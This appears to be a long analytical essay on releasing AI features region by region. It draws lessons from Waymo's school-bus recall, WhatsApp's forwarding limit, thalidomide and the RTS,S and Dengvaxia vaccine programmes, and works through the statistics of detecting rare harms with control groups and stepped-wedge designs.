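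The United States was also a poor choice for limiting harm, because Google was exposing hundreds of millions of people to the feature in one step. It was a good choice for finding errors quickly, since so many users were looking for them, but they were best at finding funny ones. An answer about glue on pizza is obviously wrong, while a plausible but wrong range for a blood test might mislead a patient without anyone posting a screenshot. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that AI Overviews had given misleading health information, including on the normal results of liver tests, and Google removed some of the summaries.

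### Waymo's expansion and the school buses of Austin

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the most developed system of the five for deciding when to open in a new place. It usually starts by driving a city's streets with a trained specialist behind the wheel. It compares the software's performance there with its performance in other cities, looks for local differences and adjusts the software where necessary. Then it runs cars with nobody at the wheel, typically carrying its own employees, before it opens the service to the public.

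Before Waymo approves a release, its engineers review publicly described criteria, including the expected risk of collisions, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and compliance with traffic rules. This is close to a gate, but Waymo itself judges whether the release has passed. Some states add their own checks. California requires permits before driverless cars can carry paying passengers, while Texas required no comparable permit when Waymo opened to the public in Austin in March 2025. Looser rules can attract companies, as when Uber moved its self-driving tests from California to Arizona.

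By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company calculated that they had been in about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities. That overall figure did not show that the cars repeatedly behaved dangerously around school buses.

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to let children on or off. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's summary of the investigation, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists media reports as the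 reason.

Most of the known cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses came from Austin. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 since the start of the school year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that a car that had stopped or was stopping for a bus could drive on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. This is arguably worse than it sounds, because a child who sees a car stop may think it is safe to cross.

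In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. A recall of driverless taxis can be a software update, and Waymo had already installed this one on every affected car by 17 November. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release.

A company can enter cities one at a time and still send a new fault to all of them at once in an update. Waymo had opened in Austin in March, so if the faulty software really arrived in August, no test before the Austin launch could have caught it. The recall also covered far more cars than Waymo was running in Austin. To catch such faults in one region first, a company would have to release its major updates region by region too.

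Waymo quickly updated its software. The Austin school district asked it to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused because it believed its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 18 November, the day after it finished installing the fix, Waymo announced driverless operations in Miami, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to follow.

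The fix did not fully work. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's finding that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

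The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) adds that the company says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. This is weaker evidence than a count of violations would be, because schools were closed for part of that time and a car can break the law without getting a citation, but it suggests that later updates may have helped.

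Waymo responded more cautiously to two other faults in 2026. When it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits on its service while it developed a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA's recall notice. It restricted freeway driving in the same way after finding that cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA. In these partial rollbacks, the company withdrew the feature from the situations where it failed and kept it running elsewhere. Austin's schools had asked for much the same thing, but the freeway restriction came months too late for them to use as a precedent.

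Finding this fault depended partly on the location. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film drivers who pass illegally, so the district had its own evidence and did not depend on Waymo to report violations. A city without such cameras might have had just as many incidents and known about few of them. Britain has no equivalent rule about stopping for school buses, so testing a driverless taxi only in London could not have revealed the fault.

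### WhatsApp's forwarding limit, a safeguard tried in one country

A company can also introduce a protective measure region by region. In 2018 mobs in India killed more than 20 people after false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp, the messaging app owned by Facebook. WhatsApp couldn't search for the rumours and delete them because its encryption prevents it from reading messages, so it made all forwarding slower. In July it announced a test in which users in India could forward a message to only five chats at once, while users elsewhere could forward it to 20. In India it also removed the one-tap forwarding button beside photos and videos.

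A user limited to five chats could still reach up to 1,280 people in a single step, compared with 5,120 under the limit of 20, because each chat could be a group of up to 256 people. Anyone who wanted to reach more had to repeat the process, and most people presumably didn't bother.

India was a sensible place to begin because the killings were happening there and WhatsApp said that Indians forwarded more messages, photos and videos than people in any other country. If the limit had little effect in India, it would probably have little effect anywhere. In January 2019, after about six months, WhatsApp extended the limit of five worldwide, explaining that the test had significantly reduced forwarding. The company later put the worldwide reduction at 25%.

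This is the clearest of the five cases in which a company tried something in one country, judged that it had worked and expanded it for that reason. But WhatsApp measured forwarded messages, not the violence it wanted to prevent. Indian police were also arresting suspects and warning the public about rumours during those months, so a fall in killings would not have shown that the limit was responsible. In 2019 a team led by Philipe de Freitas Melo, a Brazilian computer scientist, simulated the spread of messages using data from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They found that forwarding limits could delay misinformation considerably but not stop highly viral content from spreading.

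Releasing a risky feature region by region protects people in later regions while they wait, but releasing a safeguard that way leaves them exposed. Brazil held a presidential election in October 2018, three months after the Indian test began, and false stories circulated widely there on WhatsApp. Three Brazilian researchers and fact-checkers publicly asked the company to limit forwarding to five chats in Brazil, as it had in India, before the final vote. WhatsApp replied that there was not enough time, although it had made the change in India within days. Brazil did not get the limit until January.

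## What does medicine's experience of phased introduction show?

Medicine has a longer record of staged release than software does. In the best-documented case, health ministries in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi gave the RTS,S malaria vaccine to children in some districts and withheld it in others, partly to find out whether it was safe. The record also includes thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in dozens of countries before anyone realised that it injured babies in the womb.

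Researchers test a new medicine on progressively larger groups of people. In phase 1 they usually give it to a few dozen volunteers, mainly to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 typically involves up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the medicine with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands. When regulators approve a medicine, they usually do not know how often it causes very rare reactions, what it does over many years, or how it affects people the trials excluded, such as pregnant women. *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* (Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of anaphylaxis, a sudden, severe allergic reaction that is usually too rare for trials to measure accurately. Companies and health authorities therefore keep collecting evidence after approval, through phase 4 studies and reports from doctors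 and patients.

### Thalidomide and the country that waited

Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957, without prescription, as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness. Companies eventually sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe, according to the review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. The drug damaged the limbs, eyes, ears and internal organs of babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of injured children at about 5,000 in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide.

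The United States never approved thalidomide as a sedative. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the application in September 1960, and its reviewing medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to authorise the drug because she was concerned about missing safety data, as *Safety in treatment* recounts. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey had to keep asking for more evidence to keep thalidomide off the market.

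Kelsey soon had a better reason to object. The *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from a doctor, Leslie Florence, about patients who had taken thalidomide for eight months to two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* lists their symptoms, including tingling in the feet and then the hands, cramps and unsteadiness. Kelsey asked the company to show that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves would not also harm a foetus. In November 1961, while the application was still pending, the German doctor Widukind Lenz linked the drug to the birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew it within days.

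Later regions can therefore learn from earlier ones, but Americans needed some luck. The company applied three years after the German launch. If it had applied in 1957, Kelsey would have had no evidence from foreign patients. She also acted on a warning about a harm other than the birth defects, and a less demanding reviewer could easily have dismissed it as a side effect to mention on the label. Her refusal did not protect everyone, because the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called trials, and some American babies were born with the same defects.

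Evidence of harm emerged far too slowly in West Germany, the first region. Doctors recorded the first known case in 1956, before the drug went on sale, but nobody established the link for about five years, even though the injuries were severe and visible at birth. *The Duogynon controversy* partly blames West Germany's weak drug laws and poor communication between scientists and clinicians. In the meantime, dozens of other countries allowed the drug without first checking what had happened in West Germany.

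A country that waits avoids some bad drugs but also goes without good ones in the meantime. After thalidomide, the FDA became stricter, and new drugs began to reach Americans later than people in other countries. *Regulatory efforts to address the access gap for foreign new drugs* dates the discovery of this "drug lag" to 1973 and credits a 1992 law with speeding up the FDA's reviews.

### Three warning signs in a malaria vaccine trial

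A phase 3 trial tested GSK's malaria vaccine RTS,S (Mosquirix) from 2009 to 2014 in about 15,000 infants and young children in seven African countries. Among those aged 5 to 17 months who received four doses, the vaccine prevented 39% of malaria cases over four years. But the trial also produced three safety signals, or patterns that might indicate harm: more meningitis, more cerebral malaria (a form that affects the brain) and more deaths among girls.

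The table compares the trial figures with what researchers later found in the pilots. The trial figures come from *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* and from Doshi (2020), *WHO's malaria vaccine study represents a "serious breach of international ethical standards"*. About twice as many children in the trial received the vaccine as the control injection, so 21 cases in the vaccine group against 1 in the control group means a rate about ten times as high. In the last column, a ratio of 1 means no difference, and the brackets show the statistical uncertainty.

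| Signal | Phase 3 trial, older age group: vaccine against control | Pilots after 24 months: ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 21 cases against 1 | 0.63 (0.22 to 1.79) |
| Cerebral malaria | 43 cases against 10 | 1.03 (0.61 to 1.74) |
| Deaths among girls | 2.3% against 1.1% | 1.03 (0.88 to 1.21), effect on girls compared with boys |

There were good reasons to doubt that the vaccine had caused any of this. The cases did not cluster soon after vaccination, vaccinated infants in the trial did not get meningitis more often than those in the control group, and unusually few girls had died in the control group. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviewed the vaccine for use outside Europe, thought the signals were probably due to chance and gave a favourable opinion in 2015.

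But rejecting a good vaccine would have led to many deaths, because malaria kills hundreds of thousands of African children a year. Giving millions of girls a vaccine that doubled their risk of death would also have led to many deaths. Advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended large pilots, and WHO agreed in January 2016.

### How the pilots worked

WHO invited African health ministries to take part. Ten countries responded positively, and WHO chose Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, according to its Q&A page *Malaria* (2020). The criteria included the ministry's wish to take part, enough malaria for the vaccine to matter, a working vaccination programme and the capacity to assess safety.

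Asante, Mathanga and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*, describe how the countries divided the pilot regions into 158 areas of about 100,000 people each. A statistician helped prepare possible splits of the areas into two groups with similar levels of malaria, vaccination and access to health care. In each country, a community representative then picked one split at random. Half the areas introduced the vaccine in 2019 and the other half waited.

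This was regional staging by district rather than by country, and it provided a much better control group. If Malawi had introduced the vaccine everywhere and Zambia had waited, any difference in deaths between them might have come from the weather, the hospitals or a change in government policy. Districts in the same country share many of these conditions, and random selection makes it unlikely that the remaining differences all favour one side.

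To detect harms, the researchers also trained staff at 18 hospitals to diagnose meningitis and cerebral malaria, and built a network of 26,000 local people who reported children's deaths. Comparing ordinary side-effect reports from areas with and without the vaccine could have made a safe vaccine look dangerous. Schellenberg and colleagues point out that most doses fell at ages when children received no other vaccine. Even if meningitis was equally common everywhere, a health worker in the vaccine areas might report a case as a possible side effect, while nobody would in the other areas because there was no recent vaccination to blame.

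Expansion beyond the pilots also depended on their results. Milligan and Fogelson (2024), in *Statistical report, RTS,S/AS01 Malaria Vaccine Pilot Evaluation (MVPE)*, explain that under a framework WHO proposed in 2019, it could recommend wider use once the three safety concerns were "satisfactorily resolved" and the data on severe malaria and deaths were consistent with a benefit. "Satisfactorily resolved" leaves room for judgement, but the statistical plan was more exact, setting the number of cases needed for a 90% chance of detecting effects as large as those in the trial. WHO could make the recommendation before it had final results on deaths or on the fourth dose, and could use those results to refine it later.

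### What the pilots found, and what happened next

By April 2021, more than 650,000 children had received at least one dose, and Asante and colleagues found no evidence of any of the three safety signals. They could rule out effects on meningitis and girls' deaths as large as those in the trial, but could not do so for cerebral malaria. Hospital admissions for severe malaria were 32% lower among children old enough to have had three doses. WHO recommended the vaccine for wider use that October.

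Some researchers had wanted WHO to wait longer. *WHO's rollout of malaria vaccine in Africa*, an analysis in the *BMJ*, urged WHO to judge the vaccine by overall deaths and to follow children for four to five years first. WHO went ahead with less certainty, and the final data supported its decision. Milligan and Fogelson report that the results after 46 months strengthened the evidence on safety and showed a 13% reduction in deaths, with an uncertainty range of about 3% to 22%.

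A comparison with a control group can need correcting, as it did for that 13% figure. CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids* reports that among children eligible for three doses, 5,576 died in the vaccine areas and 6,152 in the comparison areas, which is 9% fewer. Among children too old or too young for the vaccine, 7,534 died in the vaccine areas and 7,044 in the comparison areas, which is 7% more. The vaccine areas apparently had more child deaths to begin with, or recorded them more completely, so the simple comparison understates the benefit. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a reduction of about 15%. The researchers made this calculation separately for each country and combined the results, which gave 13%.

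By these figures, roughly 800 of the 6,152 children who died in the comparison areas might have lived if the vaccine had been given there from the start and had worked equally well. Nobody knew that in 2019, and WHO presented random selection as a fair way to share limited doses. Still, the comparison areas in Ghana did not get the vaccine until February 2023, 16 months after WHO had recommended it.

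Wider use was slow at first because vaccine was scarce. *Status of Malaria Vaccine Introduction* (Ly, Walldorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how WHO shared out the available doses in 2023, giving priority to areas with high child mortality and a lot of malaria. In January 2024, Cameroon became the first country outside the pilots to introduce the vaccine routinely. A second malaria vaccine, R21, ended the shortage, and by March 2026, 25 countries were using malaria vaccines.

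It made sense to choose countries differently in the two stages. The first stage was meant to detect harm and measure benefit, so it needed countries with good health systems. After that, countries could be chosen by need. Health systems are often weakest where need is greatest, so a rare side effect would have been hard to detect there.

### Were parents taking part in research?

In February 2020 Doshi reported in the *BMJ* that parents in the vaccine areas were not being told their children were in a study. Charles Weijer, a Canadian bioethicist, called the lack of informed consent "a serious breach of international ethical standards". WHO relied on implied consent, meaning health workers told communities about the vaccine and treated a child's presence at the clinic as agreement.

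Doshi also obtained training material that WHO had shared with the three countries. It covered the signals for meningitis and cerebral malaria but not the deaths among girls. WHO said there was too little evidence to classify these deaths as a known or even a potential risk. Anders Björkman, a Swedish malaria expert, replied that they were still a potential risk, whatever the evidence for calling them a known one.

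WHO defended the pilots as a vaccine introduction, not a research activity. Regulators had approved the vaccine, national programmes were delivering it alongside other childhood vaccines, and parents could refuse it. WHO added that communities were told it was a pilot introduction. According to *WHO Malaria Vaccine ‘Rollout’ In Africa Raises Ethical Questions* (Borfitz, 2020), WHO replied in the *BMJ* that the evaluation met national and international ethical standards. Ethics boards at WHO and in all three countries had approved the evaluation, and the researchers asked for consent before collecting data beyond routine care.

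Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University, told Borfitz that the vaccine's approval was a "red herring", because researchers often run trials of approved treatments and still ask for consent. He thought the pilots were research because WHO and the ministries had chosen the areas partly to answer a scientific question. WHO says it follows international guidelines, and members of the committee that wrote them took a similar view in their own letter to the *BMJ*.

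The critics have the better argument on this point. A health ministry that only wanted to prevent malaria would have had little reason to choose districts by lot and compare deaths between them. WHO's omission of the girls' deaths from the training material is harder to defend than the lack of a signed form, since checking that signal was one of the main purposes of the pilots. The vaccine turned out to be safe for girls, but parents in 2019 had to decide without knowing that, and many would surely have wanted to hear about the concern. A company that opens an AI feature in one country to see whether it is safe will face the same temptation to call the test an ordinary launch. (What the company owes those users is a larger ethical question.)

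### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

In April 2016 the Philippine government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first licensed dengue vaccine, in the regions where dengue was most severe. In November 2017 its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never been infected. The government suspended the programme, but according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, over 830,000 children had already received at least one dose.

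The dengue virus has four types, and a second infection is often more dangerous than the first. In people who have never had dengue, the vaccine seems to act like a first infection, so their first real infection can be as severe as a second. Researchers estimated that 80% to 85% of the vaccinated Philippine children had already had dengue. That leaves roughly 125,000 to 165,000 who had not, and the vaccine may have put them at greater risk.

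Sanofi had some warning from its trials, in which vaccinated children aged two to five were more likely than unvaccinated children to go to hospital with dengue in the third year. Regulators therefore licensed the vaccine only for people aged nine and over. Age was a rough substitute for past infection, since older children have had more time to catch dengue. The age limit excluded many of the children at risk, but not all.

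The 2017 finding came from a new analysis of Sanofi's trials, not from the Philippine schools. The government had started in particular regions but had not set aside randomly chosen areas for comparison. Even with a control group, it might have missed the harm if it had looked only at the average result, because most children had already had dengue and could benefit from the vaccine. To find the harm, researchers had to separate the children by past infection, which requires some idea in advance of who might react differently.

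The missing comparison also made the crisis harder to resolve. The vaccine protects only some of the people who get it, so some vaccinated children would have developed severe dengue anyway. Many Filipinos nevertheless blamed the vaccine for every dengue death among vaccinated children, and nobody could easily show them which deaths it had caused.

The damage spread to other vaccines. In 2015 the Philippines was among the ten countries most confident in vaccines, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television coverage. After the scare, vaccination rates fell sharply and outbreaks of measles and polio followed. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of parents and other caregivers near Manila, reports that trust in the government also declined. A failed rollout can therefore cause more harm than the product does directly.

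### Drug prices and uneven withdrawals

Careful pilots like the one for RTS,S are unusual. Drug companies often choose where to launch first based on prices and market size. In 2005 the economists Patricia Danzon, Richard Wang and Liang Wang published a study of 85 new drugs in 25 countries during the 1990s. Countries with lower expected prices or smaller markets got fewer of the drugs and waited longer for them, even after the economists accounted for national income. A company may delay a launch in a low-price country even if it could make a profit there, because other governments may demand the same price and traders may resell the drug in more expensive markets.

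New drugs still reach some European countries later than others, although delays have shortened. *Changes in launch delay and availability of pharmaceuticals in 30 European markets* found that the average delay fell from about 38 months in 2000 to 12 months in 2017. The Netherlands, Sweden and Germany got new drugs fastest, while Bosnia-Herzegovina, Serbia and Turkey waited longest.

Countries that get a drug later could learn from those that had it first, but countries often fail to act on each other's bad experiences. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied medicines that at least one country withdrew between 1953 and 2013. Of the 462, only 43 were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Withdrawals were less likely in Africa than on other continents. For half the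 medicines, no country withdrew the drug until six years or more after the first report of the harmful reaction.

Some of this variation is reasonable. A drug that occasionally damages the liver may be worth keeping where patients have no alternative, and the evidence was often thin, with 72% of withdrawals based on anecdotal reports. But it seems unlikely that differences in medical need explain most of a gap as large as 43 against 179. Publishing a problem found in the first region does little for later regions unless somebody in those regions has the duty and the power to respond.

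### Adaptive licensing

The closest regulatory model for a staged rollout is adaptive licensing, which Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency and his colleagues set out in 2012. Regulators usually make one main decision, whether to approve a drug, and its use can then grow very quickly. Under adaptive licensing, they first approve the drug for a small group of patients, typically people with a serious illness and few alternatives. The company collects more data under a plan agreed in advance, and the regulator widens or changes the licence as the evidence comes in. *Accelerating development, registration and access to medicines for rare diseases* describes adaptive licensing as a "graded, tightly-managed market entry".

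The EMA tested the idea in a pilot project and renamed it adaptive pathways. *Enhancing translational research impact through collaborative process innovation* explains why it was hard to put into practice. Earlier access means the first decision rests on less evidence, so regulators and the insurers or health services that pay for drugs take on more risk. Companies may face more commercial risk too. The promised studies may also arrive late or never, while patients and doctors come to depend on the drug, which makes it difficult to withdraw.

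Adaptive licensing stages access by patient group, so it is closer to trusted access than to a regional rollout. An AI company could copy its sequence of decisions, in which an outside body agrees in advance what evidence the company must collect and can keep the release small until that evidence arrives. None of the technology launches described earlier had an outside body in that role at every step, although California's permits for driverless taxis come fairly close.

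### From vaccines to AI features

The RTS,S pilots worked partly because the researchers knew what to count. Children's deaths and admissions for meningitis are hard to misclassify. Some AI harms, such as the disputed payments in the spending assistant example, are nearly as clear. But it is much harder to define when a companion chatbot has made someone dependent, or when an assistant has manipulated a voter.

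Control groups would also work well for AI features, and in some ways AI companies have an easier task than health ministries. They can choose users at random in seconds and record what the feature did without field visits. But they would have to look equally hard for harm in both groups. If only users with the assistant have an easy way to report harm, such as a "report a problem" button, the company will repeat the mistake that Schellenberg and colleagues warned about, because ordinary fraud will produce reports in that group and none in the other. Bank disputes avoid this problem, since people in both groups can file them.

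The pilots also had more independent evaluation than a typical software test. GSK ran its own phase 4 studies, but research institutions in the three countries carried out the main evaluation, and an independent board reviewed the safety data every six months. An AI company could do something similar by giving outside researchers its logs and letting them publish what they find.

Software that runs on a company's servers is easier to roll back than a vaccine, which cannot be removed once given. This justifies shorter trials for many AI features, provided that any harm also appears quickly and can be repaired.

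The biggest difference between a vaccine and an AI feature is that the vaccine stays the same. The RTS,S that children received in 2021 was the same product that researchers had begun testing in 2019, so two years of evidence applied to children in the next country. An AI feature may change every week, as the company adjusts its instructions, connects new tools or replaces the underlying model. Anthropic's Claude Fable went from version 5 to 5.2 between June and November 2026. A feature tested for 24 months in one region would probably reach later regions running on a model that was not in use for most of the test.

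A company could freeze the feature during the observation period, but it would then have to leave known faults in place or make exceptions for urgent repairs. A more practical rule would allow small fixes and restart the observation period after any change that could affect the risk, such as a new model or permission to spend more money. Someone would have to decide which changes count, and the company would have a strong incentive to call most of them small. Fraudsters can also change their methods even if the company changes nothing. If they do, three quiet months in the first region would be evidence only about their earlier methods.

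## How much can a first region reveal about a feature's risks?

A first region can reveal a common harm fairly quickly if the company keeps a control group there. It reveals much less about rare harms. Comparing the first region with another country also gives weaker evidence than you might expect from the number of users.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose 40,000 people use the spending assistant for three months and none loses a serious amount of money. This doesn't prove that the assistant is safe, though the company would like to conclude that it is. Surgeons face the same temptation after a run of operations without a disaster. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of the "rule of three", which Hanley had described in 1983: if none of n patients suffers an event, we can be 95% confident that the risk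 is at most about 3/n.

The rule takes only a few steps to derive. Let p be the chance that the feature harms any one user. The chance that one user escapes harm is 1 − p, and the chance that all n users escape is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that what happens to one user does not affect the others. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

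Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

| Users without any harm | Highest risk that fits the record | Possible cases among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 75,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 600 |

The spending assistant's clean record is still consistent with up to about 750 serious losses among the company's 10 million subscribers, though the true number could be zero. Smaller samples can miss much higher risks. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

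The rule also assumes that the company notices every case. If only one harmed user in ten complains, the upper bound is ten times as high, and there could be as many as 30,000 cases among a billion users even after a million apparently unharmed ones. Microsoft's missed complaints in India suggest this is a realistic worry.

The assumption that users' risks are independent is also doubtful for fraud. If criminals have not yet noticed the assistant, all 40,000 users are safe for the same reason, and the absence of fraud among them is weak evidence of what will happen once criminals notice it.

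### Harms too rare for one country

Suppose a feature causes a grave event once per 100 million user-weeks, where a user-week is one person using the feature for one week. A first region with 5 million users produces 40 million user-weeks in eight weeks, so the company should expect 0.4 events. It would have a 67% chance (e^−0.4) of reaching its gate without seeing any. If the company then released the feature to a billion people, the feature would cause about ten such events a week.

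For a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, the company needs enough user-weeks to expect three events. That is 300 million user-weeks, which would take the first region 60 weeks. A worldwide launch to a billion people would reach that total in about two days.

Starting in one region can still be safer than launching everywhere at once, because after an event is noticed, someone has to trace it to the feature and decide what to do. If that takes four weeks, a worldwide release would cause about 40 more events in the meantime, while a release in the first region alone would probably cause none.

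The company can learn more by counting near misses, which are much more frequent than the harm. If the assistant nearly pays a fraudulent shop 1,000 times for every grave loss, the first region should produce about 400 near misses in those eight weeks. The company would have to check that the near misses lead to the harm it is worried about.

A company can also test the feature on deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that conversations involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are too rare for the company to rely on everyday usage alone. Before releasing a model, OpenAI also tests it on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. These tests can show how a model fails, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use.

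### A harm common enough to measure

In the same document, OpenAI estimates that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. These figures imply about 560,000 people a week.

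Many of those people would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

Suppose the company wants to know whether a voice companion raises this rate by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%. It gives the companion to a random half of the users in the first region and keeps the other half as the control group. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, set out the standard formula for the number of people in each group, which for a rare event is roughly:

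n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual rate, 0.0007, and d is the rise the company wants to detect, 0.00007. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. The answer is about 2.2 million people in each group.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of people. In groups of that size, the company should find about 1,568 people with these signs in the control group and 1,725 in the other, a gap of 157. Chance alone typically moves the gap by about 56 in either direction. The expected gap is 2.8 times as large as that, which is 1.96 plus 0.84. (A more exact version, which allows for the greater variation at the higher rate, gives about 2.35 million.)

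A country with 5 million users is therefore just large enough. Larger effects are much easier to detect, and detecting a 20% rise would take only about 600,000 people in each group.

These numbers hold only if the company can recognise every case, which it cannot. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector catches every real case but also flags one healthy user in 1,000. Among a million users, it flags 700 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. A 10% rise in real cases adds 70 people to the 1,700, an increase of about 4%. To detect that increase, the company would need about 5.4 million people in each group, more than the whole region has.

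The detector makes the same kinds of mistake in both halves of one region, but it may make different kinds in two countries with different languages. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly change the numbers.

### Why one country against another is weak evidence

If the company gives the feature to everyone in the first region, it has no control group there and has to compare the region with another country, so adding more users helps little.

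People in the same country share a health service, a news cycle and a season, so their outcomes tend to move together. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, where a cluster is any group that shares a setting. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the usual correction, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

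Here m is the number of people in each cluster. Researchers who assign whole clusters to each treatment need to multiply the sample size by the design effect. With 20 trainees at each teaching site and a correlation of 0.05, for example, the design effect is 1.95, so a study needs almost twice as many trainees.

Countries are much larger clusters, so even a tiny correlation matters. With an illustrative correlation of 0.00001, and an event that affects 0.07% of people, countries' true rates would typically differ from the average by about 12%, which seems quite plausible for mental health. A country with 2.2 million users would then have a design effect of about 23, and its users would provide only as much information as 96,000 independent people. That number can't exceed 100,000 (1 divided by the correlation), however many users the country has.

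Hemming and colleagues' quick check is that the number of clusters in each group must be greater than the sample size the group would need if people were independent, multiplied by the correlation. For the voice companion, 2.24 million times 0.00001 is 22.4, so the company needs at least 23 countries with the feature and 23 without. With exactly 23 in each group, each country would need almost 4 million users. With 30, about 300,000 users per country would be enough.

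Comparing just two countries falls far short of this. Under the same assumption, two countries would differ by 10% or more over half the time even if neither had the feature. Even a company that knew exactly how much countries vary could reliably detect a rise only if it were about 47% or more.

In practice, two countries are too few to show how much countries vary. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) made a similar objection in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* to a Thai study of older people with depression. The study had recruited 41 people at each of two hospitals and tried a therapy at only one. They pointed out that this design could not separate the therapy's effect from the hospital's. A company comparing two countries has the same problem, even with 5 million users in each.

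*Randomised and non-randomised studies* sets a minimum of four clusters per group, because fewer cannot produce a statistically significant result. Counting the possible groupings helps explain why. Six countries can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the most lopsided result in either direction has a 2 in 20 chance of arising by luck, twice the usual 5% limit. Eight countries can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, which lowers the chance to about 3%.

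A company can still notice a harm that is very large or easy to trace. If card disputes triple in the week the spending assistant launches, or its logs show it paying a fake shop, the company hardly needs data from a second country to identify the problem.

### Several countries in random order

A company that plans to release a feature in many countries can learn more by choosing the order at random. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. Brown and Lilford's *The stepped wedge trial design* (2006) describes how every participant or cluster receives the treatment by the end, in random order.

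With 40 countries, for instance, the company could draw lots to form eight waves of five and open one wave every two months. After the third wave, 15 countries would have the feature and 25 would still be waiting. The company could compare the two groups in the same month, and could also compare each country with its own past. (The RTS,S pilots drew lots too, but divided the areas into only two groups.)

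Random order is important because companies otherwise tend to start in unusual countries, such as those that are richer, more enthusiastic about technology or less strictly regulated. If those countries do well, the reason may have nothing to do with the feature. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* concludes that when a phased introduction is inevitable, a stepped wedge design provides better evidence than most evaluations without random assignment.

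Researchers using the design also have to adjust for time. More countries have the feature in later months, so anything else that changes over that period, such as an economic downturn, could look like an effect of the feature. Comparing countries with and without the feature in the same month largely avoids this.

*Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* mentions another practical advantage of stepped-wedge trials, which is that every cluster eventually gets the treatment. Some clusters refuse to join an ordinary trial because they might end up in the control group.

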